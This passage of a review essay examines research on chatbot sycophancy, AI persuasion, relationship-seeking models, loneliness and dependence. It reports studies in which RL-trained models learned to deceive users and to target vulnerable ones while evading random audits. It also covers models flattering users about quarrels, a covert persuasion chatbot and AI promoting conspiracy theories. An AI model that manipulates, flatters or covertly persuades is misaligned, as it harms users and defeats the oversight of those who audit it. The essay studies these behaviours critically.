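A company can also train a model directly on feedback from its users, such as thumbs-up ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this using reinforcement learning with simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so won positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

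If a manipulative reply pleases a few users and annoys the rest, a model that manipulates everyone will score badly. A model that can tell the two groups apart can win approval from the few without annoying the others. This behaviour is also hard to catch. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, an auditor who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them (0.98^50).

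The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit people without being instructed to, and that good average behaviour is weak evidence of safety. Because the users were simulated, it does not show how often real people reward manipulation. OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT update of April 2025, covered in a later section, raised similar concerns about feedback from real users.

Later work has found that a chatbot can treat users differently without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user immediately before a message designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points, more than twice the effect of the grading instructions, though the two experiments used different models. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when the conversation was someone else's, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. Companies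 that use memory to build rapport may therefore also make their chatbots more likely to agree with users who are wrong.

### Reducing sycophancy while keeping warmth

Telling a chatbot to put accuracy first reduces sycophancy, but it can also make the chatbot colder. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with several turns. Under ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely failed to acknowledge feelings that deserved acknowledgement. When told to prioritise accuracy, all eight became less sycophantic, but seven failed more often to acknowledge users' feelings, and about half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test of four assistants, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased such failures in two.

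Shi and colleagues had the same problem when they told GPT-4o-mini to reserve warmth for emotional topics. The model scored 74.6% on trivia, slightly above its 73.2% with the plain prompt, but its counselling replies were less empathetic than with a prompt that banned emotional language. Some models seem to have difficulty applying a written rule about when to be warm.

Training may separate the two qualities better. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) used less agreeable characters in empathetic fine-tuning. All the resulting models were warmer than the originals. They were also safer, but scored modestly lower on a test of broad knowledge.

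The paper's explanation involves directions in a model's internal activity, which researchers can treat as a long list of numbers. If one direction corresponds to warmth and another to unsafe compliance, and the angle between them is *θ*, then:

change in compliance = change in warmth × cos *θ*

When the directions for warmth and compliance are close together, cos *θ* is near 1 and added warmth brings nearly as much compliance. A developer can add warmth alone if the directions are at right angles, where cos *θ* is 0. In three of four models, the new method brought the directions closer to a right angle than ordinary warmth training did. But ordinary warmth training also moved them that way and still made models less safe, so the angle can't be the whole explanation.

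In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied what models infer about the user. They gave models requests for personal advice, including posts by people who were in the wrong, and asked for the most likely descriptions of the writer. The most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". For ordinary chats, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

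The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents an idea, such as that the user wants reassurance. By adjusting the activity that a probe had identified, they could make the model less sycophantic. This is more precise than a general instruction to be accurate because it changes one inference about the user, but it isn't perfectly predictable. The researchers expected that strengthening the idea that the user wanted objectivity would reduce sycophancy, but sycophancy increased.

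The inference may often be right. Annotators picked the best of several GPT-4o descriptions and rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average. Someone who writes "I felt left out when my friend didn't invite me to her wedding" probably wants comfort. A good reply could offer it and still point out that the wedding may have been small.

Training against sycophancy can also go too far, because a chatbot should change its answer when a user gives it a good reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that such training can weaken this ability. For example, a chatbot should not call a medicine safe just because a user wrongly insists that it is, but if it has already called the medicine safe, it should change its answer when the user reads out the warning on the packet.

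Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would keep a model both warm and honest. Users might welcome more candour from an AI than human conversation would suggest. In a survey by Cheng and colleagues, people expected objective information more often when they imagined asking an AI a question than asking a person the same question. A model that learns from how people comfort each other may therefore reassure someone who wanted objective information.

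## Experiments on flattery and persuasion

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) tested whether people discount a chatbot's praise. If they did, its flattery would do little harm. The study first measured how often AI models side with their users. It then gave people an AI's verdict on a quarrel, which either approved or disapproved of their behaviour.

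### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image, not just agreeing with their factual claims. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply flatters the user even though it contradicts them.

The researchers tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had asked whether they were in the wrong and heard that they were, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Their measure was:

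endorsement rate = replies that affirm the action ÷ (replies that affirm it + replies that reject it)

This leaves out the majority of replies, which took no explicit position. The median model had 885 usable replies to the advice requests and 1,432 to the harmful statements.

The headline result, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, probably refers to percentage points rather than a relative increase. For the advice requests, human advisers endorsed 39% of the actions and the models' rate was "48% higher", which could mean 58% if the increase is relative or 87% if it is in percentage points. The second reading is more likely because the 49% is an average of the results for three sets of texts (48, 51 and 47), and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero.

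That rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts, about as often as random guessing would. They had to answer with only a verdict, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). To separate flattery from poor judgement, we would also need to know how often the models blamed writers whom Reddit users had cleared. The advice requests are better evidence of a bias towards the user. All the tests took place between March and August 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models in use in late 2026.

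### One conversation about a quarrel

The three experiments on users involved 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had blamed in a quarrel, then read a reply that either defended or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of live chat.

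The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after the flattering version than after the critical one.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Willingness to ask the same source again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" label | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
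| Own quarrel, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person in the quarrel, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, probably because they already had firm views. Based on the confidence intervals, the live chat changed people's belief that they were right by about 0.6 standard deviations and their willingness to make amends by about 0.25.

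However, these figures compare flattery with criticism. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. Some of the gap must come from the critical version lowering people's opinion of their own conduct. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiment therefore cannot show how much worse off a user is after flattery than after no conversation.

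It also cannot show that the criticism was deserved. If someone was right to refuse a reckless cousin a loan, for example, the flattering AI gave the better verdict. The imagined quarrels provide better evidence of who was at fault, because Reddit users had judged them independently, but the people imagining them had nothing at stake.

Flattery may work partly by omission, since the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Suppose a woman holds a party on a weeknight and then complains that her flatmate has stopped speaking to her. A reply about her right to enjoy her own home could be entirely true, but it would not lead her to ask whether the flatmate had an early shift.

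In the second experiment, flattery changed participants' judgement of the quarrel just as much whether they thought an AI or a person had written the advice. They still trusted the advice less and rated it lower when they thought it came from an AI, the same label penalty found in studies of empathy.

### Why flattery pays

In the live chat, users rated the flattering version 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return to it. A developer who trained on those ratings, or kept whichever version brought more users back, would therefore end up favouring flattery. The developer's figures would not include the loss to the person who never receives an apology, because that person is not a user of the product.

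The preference was not strong, though. Willingness to return differed by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so a random person who had talked to the flattering AI would score higher than one who had talked to the critical AI about 59% of the time. That is a small advantage, given that the critical AI was instructed to call the user's behaviour morally unacceptable. The study did not test a tactful AI that pointed out users' mistakes, but such an AI might well be as popular as the flattering one, in which case a developer would lose very little by making its AI honest.

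Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study reported their intentions immediately after a single conversation, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later apologised or used the AI again. Someone who feels vindicated after one conversation may still apologise a few days later. Someone who takes every quarrel to the same flattering chatbot for a year might change far more than these participants did.

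It is unclear how easily users recognise flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. But that study asked people directly about flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the flattering AI "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

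### Confidence and extreme opinions

Experiments on other kinds of judgement have had mixed results. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues found that sycophancy in models makes people more confident. According to the 2025 study's title, people's attitudes also become more extreme.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by contrast, a more sycophantic chatbot did not significantly strengthen or weaken people's initial leanings on a range of tasks, while the ordinary chatbot weakened them.

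*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found a similar asymmetry. Participants discussed issues such as housing and immigration with an AI that tried to strengthen their views, tried to weaken them, or talked about something else. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the study found no evidence that they could increase it. Perhaps people had already heard most of the arguments on their own side.

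If quarrels work the same way, much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical AI changing people's minds, while the flattering AI left them unchanged. Flattery would still do harm, because people often ask for advice to find out what they have missed. A user who gets only agreement loses that chance, even if they become no more certain.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

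In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI's ability to change minds with that of some of the most persuasive people they could recruit.

In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a person who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

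| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

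In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type and could not use their voices or faces.

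When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared. This is another reason for caution about Cheng and colleagues' results, which were measured minutes after a conversation, when effects are likely to be largest.

### Warmth, personalization or information

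Hackenburg and colleagues' best explanation for the AI's success is the amount of information it provided. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

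Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI had no significant lead.

Building rapport did not seem to help the human persuaders. They said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, shared values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to stories when a participant seemed bored by statistics.

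The results from the slower, briefer AI don't rule out a role for rapport either. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points out of 100, but their sense of being understood also fell, by 7 points. A longer reply has more room both for facts and for responding to what someone said. The AI was also told to persuade with information, so the experiment shows that AI can change minds without relying on rapport, but not what an AI that tried to build rapport could do.

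The most direct test of warmth is Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, in which GPT-4o rewrote the replies in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", while keeping the content the same. The AI's verdict affected people whether or not the tone was friendly, but the friendly tone itself made no significant difference to whether they felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends.

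Studies of other outcomes are less consistent. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites evidence that warm and competent chatbots persuade more users to donate to charity, and that warmth makes people slightly more likely to accept an AI's answer when they are unsure. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes the research on warmth as mixed and cites a study in which warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots. These results suggest that a friendly tone has a small effect at most, mainly on people who have no firm view.

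Personalization also seems to add little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* compared 19 models in a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain. Models that gave more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). Argyle (2025) also found no evidence that tailored messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one.

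The two studies had different results on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, depending on the model, but Argyle found little benefit from interaction. If conversation does help, the reason could be rapport, or just that the AI can answer the person's actual objections.

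People may even be harder to persuade when they feel there is another mind in the conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people saw an AI's opinions as fixed, so they had little reason to try to change them.

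This seems to contradict the sales trial in which telling customers they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%. But those customers could hang up, while Tomaino's participants had agreed to a discussion. Rapport might matter most for getting someone to start a conversation and stay in it, and participants in paid experiments have largely agreed to do both in advance.

Persuading people to act may also work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the strategies that taught people the most changed their attitudes the most, but did not produce more action. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. In the donation experiment, the AI used facts about what each gift would achieve, but people also rated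 it higher than the canvassers on empathy and every other quality. They may simply have thought well of whoever had convinced them.

All of these persuaders were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from friends can be unusually effective, and that AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener knows and trusts. A chatbot that someone has confided in for months might also be unusually persuasive. A good test would give all participants the same argument, but have half hear it from a chatbot they had talked to every day for two months and half from a new one.

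### Open argument, flattery and hidden intent

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group received a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second received an ordinary chatbot. The third received an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

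Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The covert chatbot could argue only when its user raised the subject, and most people probably don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy. The result is reassuring about one kind of covert influence, but it is a weak test of whether familiarity makes people easier to persuade. A companion app would have many more chances to influence how a user sees their marriage, because the user may bring it up every night. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise sees no sign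 that the large effects found in experiments have appeared in the real world.

The size of an effect does not show whether the influence was manipulative. Open argument is usually legitimate because it gives people reasons instead of bypassing or exploiting their judgement. Someone who changes their mind about a tax after hearing good evidence has used their judgement.

But 37 claims in about 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which leaves little time to weigh each one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both were about equally persuasive. An AI that persuades by making more claims than a listener can check, regardless of whether they are true, exploits the limits of the listener's judgement, even if each claim looks like a reason.

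An AI that seems helpful can still manipulate people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI changed beliefs substantially in both directions. People rated it as more collaborative when it promoted the theory, and reported more trust in AI afterwards. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theories, so developers can reduce this kind of manipulation.

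Flattery is harder to classify. A reply that defends the user may give real reasons, and friends often defend each other. The reply becomes manipulative when it works by exploiting the user's wish to be in the right, for example by leaving out the flatmate's early shift because the user would not want to hear about it.

The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment is the clearest case of manipulation, although it changed opinions the least. Its arguments may have been good, but people judge an argument partly by what the speaker wants, and the chatbot concealed its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. Labels that disclose only AI authorship have done little or nothing to make political messages or advice about quarrels less persuasive. Telling users that a chatbot is trying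 to change their minds is therefore likely to protect them better than telling them only that it is an AI.

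## Studies of use over weeks and months

Dependence and loneliness develop too slowly to show up in a single conversation. To study them, researchers have run trials in which people talk to a chatbot for several weeks, or have surveyed the same users months apart. The trials are better at showing whether chatbot use causes a change, while the surveys reach more people who use companion apps heavily and by choice.

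### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. Within each group, some people discussed personal matters, some discussed impersonal ones and others chose their own topics. The researchers asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (use that looks compulsive or unhealthy).

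In the revised version of the paper, neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they spent less time with others.

The trial randomly assigned only the voice and the topic. People who talked to ChatGPT for an hour a day might have done so because they were already lonely, so the results for heavy users don't show that heavy use harmed them. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so comparing the assigned conditions can't show that ChatGPT is harmless. With about 327 people using each mode, it could have missed differences between modes smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

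A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that voice was associated with better well-being after adjusting for usage time. That adjustment partly undoes the randomization. If an expressive voice leads lonely people to talk for longer, the voice and text users who spent the same amount of time are no longer similar groups.

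Phang and colleagues also used software to search more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Most of the cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. Since assigning people to voice made no clear difference to their well-being, much of that gap may come from who chooses to speak to ChatGPT and what they talk about.

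The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users. Of these, 1,743 were "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. Even among power users, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. A trial of ordinary adults, or an average across all users, could therefore easily miss a serious problem that affects only a few people.

### Adjusting how much a model seeks a relationship

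Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's manner more precisely. The researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model's internal activity towards relationship-seeking replies, and added a multiple of it to that activity:

steered activity = original activity + *λ* × steering vector

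At *λ* = 1, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and confided in the user. At *λ* = 0 it behaved as usual, and at *λ* = −1 it was cold and formal. Written instructions can also change a model's manner, but users can override them, and it is hard to write one exactly half as strong as another.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings of Llama 3.1 70B. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats.

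| Rating (0–100) | Lead of relationship-seeking over relationship-avoiding models | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking models |
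| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Measured only before and after |
| How helpful the model was | 0.2 (not significant) | Lead was stable |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when relationship-seeking was at about *λ* = 0.5, and people reacted less well to the most effusive model. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking, with the median 2025 model at about *λ* = 0.28. Making such a model somewhat more relationship-seeking would therefore probably increase users' attachment to it.

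Developers who rely on ratings of single conversations would also overestimate how much users will later like a relationship-seeking model. Participants gradually came to like these models less and the reserved ones more. This fits Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's theory, which implies that rapport should be easiest to simulate at first. Memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed it, so it may not be enough to sustain rapport.

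Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure of an experience, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may crave the next bet long after betting has stopped being fun. Participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less as time went on, yet became sadder at the end of conversations.

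Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. In a separate trial with only one conversation, people were about half as likely to do so a month later. These are signs of attachment, but many people also feel sad when other enjoyable activities end, such as an evening class.

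The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their wanting rose while their liking fell. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the combination was rarer than expected by chance. They classed wanting as rising in 68% of participants and liking as falling in 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% of participants would show both (0.68 × 0.41).

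The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. When the conversations with the relationship-seeking model were also personal, it was about one more for every 11.

Relationship-seeking models slightly improved people's mood during conversations, but after a month they had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to make a benefit or harm of more than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely.

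People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the personal group was no worse off than people in the one-conversation trial, and the policy group was a little better off. The gap may therefore come more from a benefit of discussing policy than from harm caused by personal conversations, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

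### Chatbots compared with strangers, diaries and ordinary life

Kirk and colleagues mainly compared one chatbot with another. Researchers who want to find out whether a chatbot relieves loneliness have to compare it with something other than a chatbot, and the answer depends on what they choose and when they measure loneliness.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, when measured soon after the conversation. In a further study, people who used a companion app every day for a week felt relief repeatedly.

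In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a chatbot, text another student they did not know, or keep a journal. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to listen actively, validate feelings and express care. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But after two weeks, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely, by about 9% according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

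This is some of the best evidence that people fare better with a human than with a chatbot. An untrained 18-year-old who expressed less empathy reduced loneliness more than a chatbot designed to be supportive. The chatbot improved students' mood after conversations, but by the end of the trial its users were about as lonely as the students who kept a journal.

Li suggests that people benefit from giving support as well as receiving it, and students were more likely to return a person's kindness than the chatbot's. A more practical explanation is that a student who texts another student for two weeks may have someone to sit with at lunch, which a chatbot can't provide however good its replies are. If that explains the result, texting a stranger in another country might have helped much less.

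The students also seem to have had little trouble leaving the chatbot. They were more likely to keep texting afterwards if their partner had been a person.

A much larger trial found that personal conversations with AI did harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the others carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial included 12,365 adults and that those assigned to AI generally found the conversations pleasant. But they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

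With about 6,000 people in each group, a trial has a good chance of detecting a difference of only 0.05 standard deviations, so the harm could be real but very small for the average person. It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". Writing about one's troubles every day in a notebook might do the same, but the French trial had no journaling group to test this. Many participants would also not have confided in a chatbot if the researchers hadn't asked them to.

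Other trials have found either no overall effect or a benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared 21 days of chatting to a companion chatbot with 21 days of word games. Among the 183 participants, social health did not differ overall between the two groups. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships, but the researchers had not randomly assigned that perception. *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (ICT&health, 2026) mentions a South Korean study in which students' loneliness fell by 15% over four weeks. Loneliness can fall during a term anyway as new students make friends, so crediting the chatbot with a drop requires a comparison group.

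### Who turns to AI for company

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must also have had such a friendship.

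Almost half of the Australians who had an AI friend rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, the most common rating was medium.

Adults do this too. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, a third had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily. Most of these people used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT rather than a companion app.

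Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier in the Gallup survey, but Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell why. For example, a woman who moves to a new city for work, where she knows nobody, might download a companion app because she is lonely. Her loneliness would then have caused her use of the app (reverse causation). The move would also have made her both lonelier and more likely to want an app, and people like her are overrepresented among app users (selection). A survey would count her as a lonely user even if the app had no effect on her or had helped a little.

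To see how large the resulting gap can be, suppose a companion app has no effect on anyone's loneliness in a town of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have just arrived. Among the newcomers, 60% are lonely and 40% use the app. Among the other 900, 20% are lonely and 10% use it.

| | Users | Lonely users | Non-users | Lonely non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 40 | 24 | 60 | 36 |
| Everyone else | 90 | 18 | 810 | 162 |
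| Total | 130 | 42 (32%) | 870 | 198 (23%) |

The share of people who are lonely is 9 percentage points higher among users, although the app has no effect on loneliness. Researchers could remove this gap by comparing newcomers only with other newcomers, but they would need to know who had just moved. People also differ in many ways that surveys don't record.

Crédoc, a French research institute, found that people who used AI for emotional support, friendship or romance had more active social lives than average but still felt lonely. A chatbot may appeal to someone who sees plenty of people but feels that none of them understands her.

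### Following users for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use rose first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for 12 months. They also tracked major life events, which might lead someone both to feel lonely and to use a chatbot.

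Folk and Dunn found that when people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. These results are often summarised as a vicious circle in which loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to loneliness, but each direction depends on a different measure. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

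*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, asked Character.AI users about their main reason for using chatbots, their friendships and their well-being. Yutong Zhang at Stanford led the study. Stanford (2026) reports that intense users with small social networks tended to have low well-being, especially if they mainly wanted companionship. Intense users who were proud of their use or found it meaningful tended to do well.

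Users who were more willing to share sensitive information also had lower well-being, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being. Zhang and her co-author Dora Zhao suggest this could be because a chatbot can't confide in return, which would fit the emphasis on mutual exchange in research on rapport. But low well-being could also lead to disclosure, since someone going through a divorce or facing a frightening diagnosis has more to confide.

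Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Disclosure at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, after accounting for initial well-being and later disclosure. The same was true of how intensely people used chatbots and whether they used them for companionship.

The researchers instead found an indirect link. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to be heavily engaged a year later, and those who were had lower well-being at that point. For intensity of use, the indirect association was −0.03, so a user one standard deviation above average at the start would be expected to have well-being only 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through this link.

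Zhang and colleagues write that less in-person contact "mainly explained" why engaged users had lower well-being. Their own figures suggest otherwise. For intensity of use:

−0.17 (link from use to time with people) × 0.14 (link from time with people to well-being) ≈ −0.02

The remaining link between use and well-being was −0.06, which was not statistically significant but was about three times as large as the part that in-person contact explained. The second survey also measured use, contact and well-being at the same time. Its results would fit equally well if using Character.AI made people depressed or if people became depressed, stopped seeing friends and then used the app more.

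About a quarter of those who answered the second survey (108 of 439) had stopped using Character.AI. Intense users were more likely to continue, but people who had used it mainly for companionship were not. The survey may understate how many people quit, because people who lose interest in an app have less reason to answer a survey about it.

### Whether the bond is attachment or addiction

Psychologists use the words "attached" and "addicted" more strictly than people often do when describing chatbot users. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, describes how Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these machines, but that the evidence did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

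In attachment theory, which began with research on infants and their parents, a person with a bond to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, gains the confidence to explore from knowing they are there, and is upset by separation. Liking a chatbot or talking to it every day is not enough to count as attachment. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness when conversations ended, which is close to distress at separation, but they did not test whether having the chatbot gave people more confidence to explore, for example by joining a club.

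Addiction also requires more than frequent use. Its signs are losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities and continuing despite harm. A person who relies on a chatbot for reassurance before a difficult phone call shows none of these signs if she makes the call and then closes the app.

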